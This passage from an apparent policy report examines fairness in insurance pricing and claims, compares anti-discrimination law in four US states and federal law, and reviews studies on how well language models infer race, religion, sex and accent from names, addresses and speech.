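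A variable that causes losses can also act as a proxy for a prohibited characteristic. Côté and colleagues studied about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec and treated the driver's credit score as the prohibited characteristic. Inexperience causes crashes, but in these data it was also associated with poor credit. In one small segment of inexperienced drivers without property insurance, where losses averaged $540, a model that left out credit scores overcharged by a median of $70. Banning driving experience would discard real information about risk, but allowing it without correction would leave the overcharge in place. The causal view therefore works better as a rule about effects than as a list of approved variables, and Pope and Sydnor's procedure is one way to apply it.

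It still doesn't resolve cases where the cause itself seems an unacceptable basis for a price. If the income explanation of credit scores is right, poverty causes claims. Yet many policymakers in the credit-score debate were unwilling to let insurers charge people more for having low earnings.

### Limits on group outcomes

The third view is that the difference between groups' premiums should be limited, even if this makes the premiums somewhat less accurate. Baumann and Loi use a six-person example to show what full equality would require. Group A has two low-risk people and one high-risk person, and group B has one low-risk person and two high-risk people. If claims cost $300 for each low-risk person and $600 for each high-risk person, they total $2,700, and the premiums in every row of the table add up to that amount.

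| Premiums | Low risk, A | High risk, A | Low risk, B | High risk, B | Average, A | Average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to expected cost | $300 | $600 | $300 | $600 | $400 | $500 |
| Partly leveled | $400 | $500 | $400 | $500 | $433 | $467 |
| Same for everyone | $450 | $450 | $450 | $450 | $450 | $450 |
| Adjusted by group | $350 | $650 | $250 | $550 | $450 | $450 |

If every low-risk person pays L and every high-risk person pays H, the average premium is (2L + H)/3 in group A and (L + 2H)/3 in group B. These averages differ by (H − L)/3, so they are equal only if L equals H. The insurer can therefore equalize them by ignoring risk, or by charging two people with the same risk $350 and $250 because they belong to different groups. In both cases, premiums no longer equal expected cost. Krafcheck, Balnozan and Huang (2026) also conclude, in the Society of Actuaries report *Fairness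 Metrics for Life Insurance*, that satisfying individual and group fairness together is usually impossible.

A limit can narrow the gap between the groups without closing it. In the second row, the gap falls from $100 to $33, and every premium is $100 away from cost. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, analyze such compromises by measuring how much the group makeup differs between an insurer's price classes. In the first row, for example, group A makes up two thirds of the $300 class and one third of the $600 class. The three researchers prove that no insurer can charge everyone exactly their cost if this difference is below a certain minimum. They also show that two classifications with the same difference can lose very different amounts of accuracy in reaching the same target for the groups, so a regulator cannot tell from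 the makeup of the classes alone how much a limit will reduce accuracy.

In the Québec data, when the price included credit scores, the premium distributions of the two credit groups were about $117 apart on a standard measure of distance, and their loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) were 0.04 apart. A price designed to equalize premiums reduced the premium gap to below $1 but raised the loss ratio gap to 0.60. The discrimination-free price fell in between, with a premium gap of $50 and a loss ratio gap of 0.34. On the French data that Xin and Huang used, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that several adjusted models redistributed premiums so heavily that they reversed the original difference in risk.

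Huang and Xin's *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* describes a compromise that permits group differences due to legitimate risk factors and restricts other group differences. Someone then has to decide which factors are legitimate, which brings back the argument about causes.

Baumann and Loi reject equal averages and propose instead that members of different groups who pay the same premium should have the same average claims. An insurer can check this because it knows both figures. But in the North and South example, group 1 customers in North cost $700 and group 0 customers cost $500, so any price that ignores group membership, including the discrimination-free price, fails the test by $200. Only a price that openly used the prohibited characteristic would pass. The test fits actuarial fairness well but is a poor guide to proxy discrimination.

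For pricing, the corrected form of the causal view is the strongest candidate for a general rule, since it lets insurers charge for theft risk and removes only what the ZIP code reveals about membership in the protected group. Going further means deciding who should subsidize whom, and a pricing model cannot justify that decision. Lawmakers may have good reasons to go further, especially when insurance is compulsory.

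### Judgment without loss data

An insurer that applies a multiplier to territory can support it with claims data, but it may have no comparable evidence when an agent recommends a worse tier after reading the email attached to an application. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) warns in *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* that discretionary decisions can embed bias, especially when underwriters apply subjective judgment inconsistently. An agent's case-by-case judgment has the same weakness, though the brief is not about language models. Even the most permissive view of actuarial fairness requires an input to predict losses, and nobody has shown that the email does.

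The insurer could look for the evidence later by comparing the claims of applicants whom the agent placed in different tiers. This takes many policies because claims are rare. About 97 percent of the Québec records contain none. If 3 percent of customers in the standard tier make a claim, and those in the worse tier claim a fifth more often, the insurer needs about 14,000 policies in each tier for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical formula. The insurer never sees claims from applicants whom the agent turned away, and it may replace the model before enough claims arrive. Even a clear difference would be evidence for the tiers as a whole, but not for the weight the agent gave to a surname or a street in one file.

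The agent's stated reasons do not fill the gap, because a language model can write a plausible story connecting almost any detail to risk, and the story may not describe what caused the decision. Limits on group outcomes are easier to apply to agents, since checking them requires only the decisions and each person's group. The actuarial defense still covers an agent that only looks up rating factors for a formula fitted to claims, provided it looks up the same factors for everyone.

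### Why claims are different

Suppose the nurse lives in North and makes the collision claim described earlier, on which the policy pays $3,700. The insurer knows that customers in North cost more on average. That was relevant to the premium, and the nurse has already paid for it, but it doesn't change what the contract requires after the crash. An insurer that offered $3,400 because of the address would be charging the nurse twice for the same risk.

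The arguments for cost-based pricing do not justify a lower claim payment. The nurse has already joined the pool, so paying the nurse less does not prevent adverse selection, and it comes too late to encourage careful driving. At the claims stage, equal treatment means that two customers with the same policy and the same damage receive the same amount. People who see insurance mainly as pooling agree, because they think the pool exists to pay for losses caused by bad luck.

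Barry and Charpentier note that at the end of the nineteenth century, American life insurers charged everyone the same premium but paid claims differently according to skin color. Paying Black customers less was effectively a price difference if their policies promised smaller benefits, but differences in mortality could not justify it if the policies promised everyone the same benefit.

An address can still be evidence about the loss, for instance because repair shops in one city charge more than those in another. Fraud is a harder case because an insurer has a legitimate reason to predict which claims are false. Suppose that 2 percent of claims from North and 1 percent from South are fraudulent. Investigating every claim from North would uncover more fraud per investigation, but 98 of every 100 claimants it delayed would be honest, and the contract entitles each of them to a decision on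 the facts of their own loss.

The fraud rates may also be wrong. Barry and Charpentier describe a model from the 1990s that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk, because hospitals had treated them faster and more of them had survived. Past investigations can distort fraud data in a similar way. If an insurer has investigated claims from North twice as often, it will have found more fraud there even if the true rates are equal. An agent that learns from those records will keep sending investigators to North.

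## What state law lets insurers use in rating, underwriting and claims

State legislatures have settled parts of this dispute differently, but most require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Texas *Insurance Code* defines all three terms. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-term profit for the coverage. It is inadequate if it cannot sustain projected losses and expenses and also either endangers the insurer's solvency or substantially lessens competition. It is unfairly discriminatory if it has no basis in sound actuarial principles, bears no reasonable relationship to expected losses and expenses, or is based wholly or partly on race, creed, color, ethnicity or national origin.

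Traditionally, unfair discrimination meant treating equal risks unequally. Texas law keeps this meaning in a separate section, which forbids unfair discrimination between people "of the same class and of essentially the same hazard" in premiums, benefits or contract terms. An insurer breaks this rule if it charges two identical drivers different prices, but not if it charges more in a ZIP code with costlier claims, because the loss data show a difference in hazard. This is true even if the claims are costlier only because of who lives there. The ban on race-based rates is stricter because it applies however well race predicts claims. But it doesn't mention proxies, and it is arguable whether the word "partly" covers the use of a ZIP code that predicts claims because of race.

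### From the 2012 survey to current statutes

Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, compiled the rules in force in 2012 in all fifty states and Washington, D.C., for nine characteristics and five lines of insurance. They found that only ten jurisdictions banned the use of race, religion and national origin in all five lines, although they had expected every jurisdiction to do so. Georgia and North Carolina did so for race and national origin but not religion. Twenty-three states had no ban on using race in auto insurance, and more than half of all jurisdictions had none in life, health or disability insurance.

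Many of the others had weaker rules, such as a general ban on unfair discrimination that named no trait. Arkansas barred insurers from refusing people "solely" because of race, which seems to allow the use of race if reliable actuarial data support it. Avraham and colleagues suspect that virtually no insurer still used race openly, so legislators may have thought a ban unnecessary, or assumed that federal law already contained one. They were more concerned about subtle discrimination, such as assumptions about risk in particular neighborhoods. They also warn that insurers may easily satisfy any rule that requires only a statistical correlation with losses.

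A later article by Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, *Towards A Universal Framework For Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, attributes much of the variation to how well a trait predicts losses, how much adverse selection a ban would cause, and how illicit the trait's use seems. Gender in life insurance fits this account. It predicts how long people live, customers know their own gender when deciding whether to buy, and in 2012 every jurisdiction except Montana expressly let life insurers use it.

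The survey is now partly out of date. California has prohibited the use of gender in auto rating since January 2019 (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates*, 2019). Michigan rewrote its list of prohibited auto rating factors in 2019, and Colorado passed a law on insurers' use of outside data in 2021.

### One driver in four states

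The table shows what auto insurers may use to set prices in four states.

| Input | California | Michigan | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | No | No | No |
| Gender | No | No | Yes, with actuarial support | Yes, with actuarial support |
| Credit history | No | Not a general credit score, but a credit-based insurance score | Yes, within the limits of the 2021 act | Yes |
| ZIP code | Only through the area's claims record | Not the postal zone, but a territory | Yes, within the limits of the 2021 act | Yes, with actuarial support |
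| Occupation | Not as a separate factor | No | Yes, within the limits of the 2021 act | No specific ban; the general rate standard applies |
| Education | Not as a separate factor | No | Yes, within the limits of the 2021 act | No specific ban; the general rate standard applies |

California's rules come from Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, and are set out in the Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026). An auto insurer must give the most weight to the driving record, then to annual mileage, then to years of driving experience. It may add an optional factor only if the insurance commissioner has adopted it by regulation and it has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Using any other criterion without approval counts as unfair discrimination, however well it predicts claims.

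California approves a student's academic standing as a factor, but not a customer's level of education. A draft rule in the California Department of Insurance's *Group Insurance Plans Under Insurance Code Section 1861.12* (2019) would have added group membership. Occupation could then have affected premiums again if the group were, for example, a nurses' association. The same draft lists relative claims frequency as an optional factor, and location affects California premiums through this factor. Under the state's auto insurance nondiscrimination law, location cannot "of itself" justify a higher premium.

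*Ison v. Lara* also shows that a state can let auto insurers use a trait that it bars businesses in general from using. California has barred businesses from discriminating by marital status since 2005, but a 1996 regulation lets auto insurers use it. Unmarried drivers sued, alleging that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married ones. In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal upheld the regulation because the civil rights act, which contains the ban, gives way to more specific law.

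Michigan's *Insurance Code of 1956* lists the factors that auto insurers may use, such as mileage, vehicle type, and age or driving experience. It expressly prohibits using sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, the customer's postal zone and credit score. It also restricts one proxy, as insurers may count the licensed drivers in a household but may not use the number "as an indirect measure of marital status". Race is not on the permitted list, which matters because a general section of Michigan law on rates names it among the traits that could justify a price difference if credible loss statistics supported it.

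Michigan bars auto insurers from basing prices on postal zones or credit scores, but both bans are weaker than they look. Insurers may still charge for location by grouping drivers into territories, as long as the postal zone itself is not the basis. The credit score ban covers only the general score from 300 to 850 that measures credit risk. The Michigan Legislature defines a credit-based "insurance score" separately, and although insurers may not refuse or cancel a policy because of it, the pricing ban does not mention it. The two scores are virtually the same, according to Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America, quoted in Bankrate's *Michigan car insurance reform bill promised fairer premiums*. In 2023 the federation found that among Michigan drivers with spotless records, those with poor credit paid 263 percent more than those with excellent credit (Michigan Public, 2023).

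Texas law bars insurers from refusing customers or charging them more because of traits that include race, gender and geographic location. Insurers may still use gender and location, but not race, when sound underwriting or actuarial principles support it. A 2005 law makes it a felony to charge a different premium because of race. As Avraham and colleagues recount, the Texas Supreme Court ruled in *Ojo v. Farmers* (2011) that state law permits credit scoring even when it has a racially disparate impact, provided the insurer does not treat people differently because of race.

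Suppose the nurse from the first section is a woman with a clean driving record, a nursing degree, poor credit and an address in an area with many thefts. In Texas, all of this can affect her premium if the loss data support it. The same is true in Colorado until the results for a protected group become worse than the law allows. Michigan insurers can't use her sex, job or degree, but they can use her territory and insurance score. In California, her premium depends mainly on her driving record, mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers there can also take the thefts into account through the area's claims record, but they can't use her credit.

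An agent that works in all four states therefore needs different limits in each. If it reads in an email that a California customer is a nurse and offers her a lower price for that reason, the insurer has probably used an unapproved criterion, even though the mistake benefits her. California also prohibits rating factors based on language. A conventional pricing formula can comply by leaving language out, but an agent is exposed to the language of every email it reads.

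### Filed rates, less visible underwriting and claims after the fact

Regulators review rates more closely than underwriting or claims. A California auto insurer files historical loss data with a class plan, which sets out its rating factors and discounts. The commissioner checks whether the data support the price differences between categories. Other states usually require rate filings too, although many let insurers use new rates before anyone reviews them. Unlike territory, an agent's reaction to an email has no multiplier that an insurer could list in a filing.

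Fewer states require insurers to file their underwriting guidelines, the rules for accepting, declining and placing applicants, but these guidelines can raise a price as much as a rating factor can. The American Academy of Actuaries' sample auto guidelines for a fictitious company require no at-fault accidents in the last three years for preferred rates, and at most one in the last five for standard rates. Insurers sometimes run several programs, often through separate companies, each with its own rating plan and guidelines. The guidelines may overlap, so that an applicant qualifies for more than one program.

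Suppose one company in such a group would charge the nurse $800 and its sister company would charge her $1,100, though neither uses occupation as a rating factor. If an underwriter or agent sends her to the second company because of her job, she pays $300 more, and a regulator who reads both rating plans finds nothing wrong with either. The Academy advises actuaries to check that such placements match credible differences in risk. It also warns that when a state bans a rating variable, insurers may change their marketing or underwriting to avoid customers they can no longer price as accurately. The ban could make insurance harder to get for some of the people it was meant to help.

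The legal tests for pricing and for refusing coverage can also differ. Michigan's general statutory rules prohibit an insurer from refusing to cover anyone because of race or sex, but allow it to consider occupation or residence if that factor is reasonably related to the risk. An auto insurer cannot use occupation to set prices but may be able to use it to refuse coverage, although Michigan's separate eligibility rules for drivers limit its choices further.

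Marketing influences who applies. Insurers can target advertisements by geography or household income, and some online platforms find people who resemble an insurer's existing customers. If those customers are mostly from one group, the new ones probably will be too. Customers who buy from an agent in person may hear about discounts that online shoppers miss. The Academy points out that these practices also affect later prices, because actuaries have less reliable claims data on people the insurer seldom reaches.

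Claims get no comparable advance review. Insurers don't file a formula for deciding whom to investigate or how much to offer. State unfair claims practices acts, many based on an NAIC model, require insurers to describe coverage honestly, investigate promptly and settle in good faith when liability is reasonably clear. The Texas Legislature's *Deceptive, Unfair, and Prohibited Practices* includes a chapter on processing and settling claims. Regulators enforce such rules after claims are handled, typically when complaints accumulate or during an examination.

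This works reasonably well for a missed deadline, which is visible in a single file, but badly for unequal treatment. If an agent sends twice as many honest claimants from North as from South to the fraud unit, each of them may still receive a lawful letter and full payment within the time limit. Someone has to compare many files to see the pattern. The traditional rule in Texas would help after that, because it covers benefits as well as premiums.

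### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) applies one standard to marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims management. It forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, color, religion, disability, national or ethnic origin, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. It does not apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies, but it does cover business owners' and general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. It also leaves in place an older provision that allows classification by sex when actuarial statistics justify it, so insurers can still use gender in auto rating.

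The act's definition of unfair discrimination begins with "include", so it adds to the term's ordinary meaning rather than replacing it. It adds the use of an external consumer data and information source (ECDIS), or of an algorithm or predictive model that uses one. The act defines an algorithm as a computational or machine learning process that "informs human decision making". This plainly covers an agent that recommends a tier to an underwriter. An insurer might argue that an agent that pays or denies claims by itself falls outside the definition because it informs no human decision. That would be odd, since such an agent has more power than one that only makes recommendations. The general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply to the insurer.

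The data or model must then "have a correlation to" a protected trait. The act sets no minimum strength for the correlation, so a weak one may be enough. JD Supra's legal commentary *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* raises the question of how insurers are supposed to establish the correlation when the act does not require them to collect data on customers' race or other protected traits.

Next, the use of the data or model must result in "a disproportionately negative outcome" for the group, whether or not the insurer intended it. This wording covers any disparate impact that follows from using the data, including the part that comes from theft rates. The commentary instead paraphrases the condition as requiring that the correlation cause the outcome, which would mean a regulator had to show something close to proxy discrimination.

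Under the last clause, a negative outcome is unfair only if it exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs. This sounds like actuarial fairness, but it has at least two possible meanings, which give opposite answers in the example of North and South with thefts. In that example, when the price ignores group membership, group 1 pays an average of $616 and group 0 pays an average of $484, a difference of $132.

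One reading compares this difference with the groups' actual losses. Group 1 costs $260 more on average, so a difference of $132 is well within the limit and the insurer has done nothing wrong. The other reading allows only the part of the difference that the ZIP code justifies by itself. Without the proxy effect, the difference would be $60, which comes from the thefts, so the other $72 would be unfair. The act does not specify which comparison to make, and Colorado's draft testing method has to use one of them.

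The choice between the two readings matters less for stereotypes that an agent picked up in pretraining. In the case where everyone costs the insurer $500 but the agent adds $30 in North, group 1 pays $18 more on average than group 0, although their losses are the same. This would be unlawful under both readings. Colorado's statute does not require a proxy to be useful, so its definition covers this case, which fits Prince and Schwarcz's definition badly.

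### External data and traditional factors

Colorado's act defines ECDIS as a source that an insurer uses "to supplement traditional underwriting or other insurance practices" or to establish lifestyle indicators. Its examples are credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, occupation, licenses, civil judgments and court records. An agent that looks up an applicant's court records is therefore using ECDIS, even if the records are public.

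The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) adapts the list to three lines of insurance and broadens the definition to data that "supplement or supplant" traditional underwriting factors. It adds biometric data, data from connected devices, and risk scores built from any of the listed sources. The auto list names telematics but omits occupation. Occupation could still count, because the word "includes" leaves the list open and the act itself names occupation. For life insurers, occupation counts as external data only if it has no direct relationship to mortality, morbidity or longevity. For health plans, the definition excludes medical records.

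Neither text defines a traditional underwriting factor. A driving record presumably is one. A credit score is expressly external, even though auto insurers have used credit scores for decades. An address could be either, since "locations" are on the list but territory is one of the oldest factors in auto insurance. The distinction matters because the act neither prohibits nor requires testing of traditional underwriting and well-established ways of settling claims, unless the insurer includes them in the testing of a model that also uses ECDIS.

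This exemption fits language model agents poorly. If an agent reads only the application form and reacts to the applicant's surname, the insurer could say that it used no external source because the name came from the customer. A regulator could reply that the model's training text is an information source that supplements traditional underwriting, but the definition's drafters did not have such a source in mind. The insurer could also claim that an agent reading an adjuster's notes merely continues a long-standing practice. The exemption becomes much harder to claim if the agent also retrieves a credit score. Whether the testing rules cover an agent could therefore depend on which tools it calls.

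### Where federal law reaches

Congress left most regulation of rating, underwriting and claims to the states. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law does not apply when it would impair a state's insurance law, unless Congress specifically made it apply to insurance. Federal anti-discrimination law therefore covers only some kinds of insurance, and it mostly does not cover private auto insurance. Section 1981, a federal civil rights statute, prohibits racial discrimination in contracts but requires proof of intent. Avraham and colleagues found only one insurance case under the statute, in which a life insurer defeated a claim that it charged Black customers more.

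The Fair Housing Act matters for home insurance because people usually need that insurance to get a mortgage. Courts had disagreed about whether the act applied to insurance, but the Department of Housing and Urban Development confirmed in a 2013 rule that it covers homeowners insurance and practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Even where the act applies, McCarran-Ferguson can defeat a claim. In *Ojo*, a federal challenge to credit scoring in home insurance, a federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether state law allowed the practice despite its racial impact. The Texas court said it did, so McCarran-Ferguson barred the federal claim.

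Health insurance has more federal rules. The Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary premiums only by listed factors, such as age, location and tobacco use, so they may not charge women more than men. Section 1557 of the act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applied that section to tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI, so the section can cover an agent that reviews requests for treatment. Courts have disagreed about whether private plaintiffs can use section 1557 to challenge disparate impact.

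The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers health insurance but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. Anderson, Lewis and Prince surveyed the fifty states and found that several regulate the use of genetic information in those other lines. An agent that reads about a parent's illness in an applicant's email may therefore be handling information that an insurer can use in underwriting one product but not another.

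Disparate impact liability is weakest where it depends on the federal government for enforcement. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give their enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot change the Court's reading of the statute, so the main federal route in late 2026 is a private lawsuit over home insurance. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) describes one such lawsuit, a class action alleging that State Farm's algorithms, not deliberate bias, caused racial disparities in claims handling.

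Auto customers have to rely on state law, whose traditional standard gives them little help against a neutral factor that predicts losses. In the abstract on Public Citizen's *Schwarcz Article on Discrimination in Insurance*, Schwarcz accuses state regulators of completely ignoring the possible disparate impact of neutral practices and of suppressing data that would reveal it. Colorado's act partly addresses the first charge. Its effect on disclosure is mixed, because insurers must report to the commissioner on the data and models they use, but the act keeps those documents confidential and bars their use as evidence in private civil suits.

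## Experiments on inference: can models recover prohibited characteristics?

A state can keep race or religion off the application form, but the rest of the file may still reveal it. Several experiments have measured how well language models guess personal traits not stated in a text or record.

### From Reddit comments to insurance files

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 real Reddit profiles, labeled them by hand with eight attributes, including age, sex, income and occupation, and asked language models to infer the attributes from the comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. The clues could be slight. For example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" pointed to Melbourne, where that maneuver is common. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense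 Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints an adapted version of the instructions, which tcall the model to act as an expert investigator in a guessing game, reason step by step about the content and language, and give its three best guesses.

The profiles are sensitive, so the researchers did not publish them. Many later studies instead use SynthPAI, a set of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7 percent accuracy on SynthPAI and 84.6 percent on PANDORA, another test collection. Its system also cites the posts behind more than 98 percent of its predictions. An insurer could use a similar tool to find the sentences in a file that reveal a trait.

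These results apply only partly to insurance. The eight attributes include sex, relationship status, occupation and education, which Michigan bars auto insurers from using to set prices, but they omit race and religion. A claimant may also write only a single page, while a Reddit user may leave years of comments. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cautions that such tests use clean data selected to contain personal clues, and that most of what people write is noisier. Accuracy is probably lower on an ordinary claim file.

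### Names, and what a model adds to BIFSG

The evidence on race is better. Several southern states record the race that voters report when they register, so researchers can check guesses against people's own answers.

The usual way to estimate race without a language model is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines figures on the racial makeup of first names, surnames and places into a probability for each group. An older version, BISG, leaves out the first name. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared 35 language models with BISG and with a version of BIFSG that also uses the middle name. Each model received the same information as the fuller formula, a voter's full name and county, and had to return one racial category. Every sample contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters,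 so random guessing among the four would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Percent correct, 2,000 voters per state | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG (surname and county) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
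| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.6 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |

Thirty of the 35 models beat the surname formula in all four states. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the fuller formula in every state, and its leads in North Carolina and Alabama are small enough that they could be due to chance. On larger samples of 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, Gemini 3.0 Flash led the fuller formula by five to six points, with most of the lead coming from Black and Asian voters. In Florida, the model correctly identified 82 percent of Black voters, compared with 67 percent for the formula, while the formula did slightly better on White voters. BISG also tends to mislabel Black people in wealthier neighborhoods as White, and the language model roughly halved that tendency in three of the states.

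Since voter files may be in the models' training data, the models could have been reproducing memorized records instead of inferring characteristics. Dasanaike found that the models' advantage over BISG held in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files have never been public, and that accuracy held for voters who registered after the models' training ended.

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state. With extended reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini classified 91 percent of voters as White, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 33 percent. An insurer that tests one version of its agent therefore learns little about how the next version will perform.

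The comparison gives the formula less than an insurer would, because an insurer has the street address and not just the county. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested several methods on 17,998 North Carolina voters. Replacing the county with the census tract, a much smaller area, raised the surname formula's accuracy from 70.7 to 74.1 percent. They then treated a language model's answer as one more piece of evidence and updated the formula's estimate by Bayes' rule:

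P(race | surname, tract, answer) ∝ P(race | surname, tract) × P(answer | race)

Suppose the formula gives a customer a 40 percent chance of being Black and a 60 percent chance of being White, and the model answers "Black" for 70 percent of Black people and 10 percent of White people. If the model answers "Black" for this customer, the probability that the customer is Black rises to (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 82 percent. In the real data, adding a model's answers improved accuracy by 3.9 to 5.4 points. Some of this gain probably came from first names, which the models received and the formula did not.

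Any method is also limited in what it can infer from a name, because many names fit more than one group. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, classified 78.5 percent of the voters correctly. For the voters it got wrong, the three language models that Pipal and colleagues tested were right only 11 to 21 percent of the time when they gave an answer.

Models infer race much more easily from names that researchers choose for their strong racial associations. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), four models recovered the intended race from all 30 names. Perceived social class also tracked race, though the share of Black-coded names rated lower-status ranged from none to 93 percent, depending on the model. Near-perfect scores on such names are little evidence of how accurately models would infer race from ordinary customers' names.

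### Refusals, wrong guesses and religion

In Pipal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only half of the voters, and 89 percent of those answers were right. For the rest it mostly declined the request or answered "Unknown". The refusals evidently depended partly on whether the request seemed to concern an identifiable person, and not only on how much information the model had. When the researchers added the voter's county, which makes a name more informative, the model answered for only 31 percent. With one wording of the request, it refused for 99 percent of names. A regulator who asks an insurer's agent to guess an applicant's race and gets a refusal therefore learns almost nothing about what the agent can infer.

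A wrong inference about race can matter as much as a right one. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for surnames typical of each racial group and kept the 1,000 it gave most consistently. Only 17 percent of Florida voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian. The list included Lee, although most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. If an underwriting agent treated customers named Lee differently because it took the name to be Asian, most of those affected would not be Asian, and an audit that compared outcomes by actual race could miss much of the effect.

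Language models can also guess traits for which BIFSG has no tables. The Census Bureau publishes no figures on surnames by religion, so the formula cannot estimate an American customer's religion. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, Dasanaike drew equal numbers of voters from the seven largest sects and gave Gemini 3.0 Flash their names and localities. The model identified the correct sect 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 97 percent for Armenian Orthodox voters to 34 percent for Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. These figures do not carry over to the United States, where names are less closely tied to religion, but some American names still suggest a religion. An insurer that screens its agent only with BIFSG would not learn whether the agent treats customers differently by religion.

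### Address and occupation

The formula depends heavily on the address. From surnames alone, it identified only 17 percent of the Black voters in the North Carolina sample, because many Black and White Americans share surnames. Adding the census tract raised this to 63 percent.

An address helps a language model infer race much less when the model has the full name than when it has only the surname. With the full name, removing the county lowered Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy in Florida only from 83.8 to 82.8 percent. With only the surname, adding the county raised accuracy from 69.7 to 76.0 percent. Hiding the address from an agent while leaving the customer's full name in the file would thus remove little information about race.

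An insurer needs to know where the car is, so hiding the name but leaving the address is the more realistic precaution. Neither Dasanaike nor Pipal and colleagues tested a language model on an address alone or gave the models any tools. An agent that can search public data could look up the racial makeup of the applicant's census tract, which is the same neighborhood information that BIFSG uses.

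An earlier paper by Dasanaike, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), tested the effect of adding other details to the name and county for 300 Florida voters. Age raised accuracy by 0.3 points and party registration by 2 points, while replacing the county with a ZIP code made no difference. With 300 people, 2 points is six voters, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

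Those details did not include occupation, which can also reveal sex. About seven in eight registered nurses in the United States are women, so a guess that a nurse is a woman will usually be right. Occupation matters more if the insurer has removed the applicant's first name, which is normally enough to infer sex. When Pipal and colleagues asked models to infer gender from the names of political science authors, a mostly Western group, each model was right at least 97 percent of the time when it answered. Occupation could also help a model infer race or national origin where a job is common in one community, but the voter studies did not measure this, and the Reddit studies treat occupation as something to infer, not as a clue.

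### A claimant's own words

Many insurers record and transcribe claimants' statements. The transcripts lose the voice but keep the grammar and word choice, which can reveal a dialect.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed that dialect alone could influence a language model's judgments. The researchers gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical criminal cases. Unlike the guessing tests, this experiment did not require models to name anyone's race. An association between the dialect and bad character was enough to affect their judgments, so a test that only asks a model to guess race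 could miss the effect. The models are now old, and the tasks did not involve insurance.

*SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers. In each trial, a model read a passage of about 200 words from one speaker and 20 remarks from another, then scored how likely the two were to share a trait. The study measured how often a pair that shared the trait scored higher than a pair that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

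| Trait, GPT-5-mini | Passages from different episodes | Passages from the same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Accent (North American or other) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Sex | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Age group | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Two people in the same episode usually discuss the same subject, so the second column better shows what their manner of speaking reveals. The model detected accent moderately well and sex slightly, but did no better than chance on age. The labels came from other AI systems that analyzed the audio, so the true figures may differ somewhat. In a small check, human listeners agreed with those systems on 88 percent of accents but only 64 percent of ages.

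The accent result is the worrying one for insurers because accent can be a proxy for national origin. But the test groups all other accents together, so it doesn't show whether a model can recognize any particular one, and it provides no evidence about African American English. A claimant's account of a collision is also shorter and more factual than a podcast, and an adjuster's questions shape much of it.

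### Medical records and photographs

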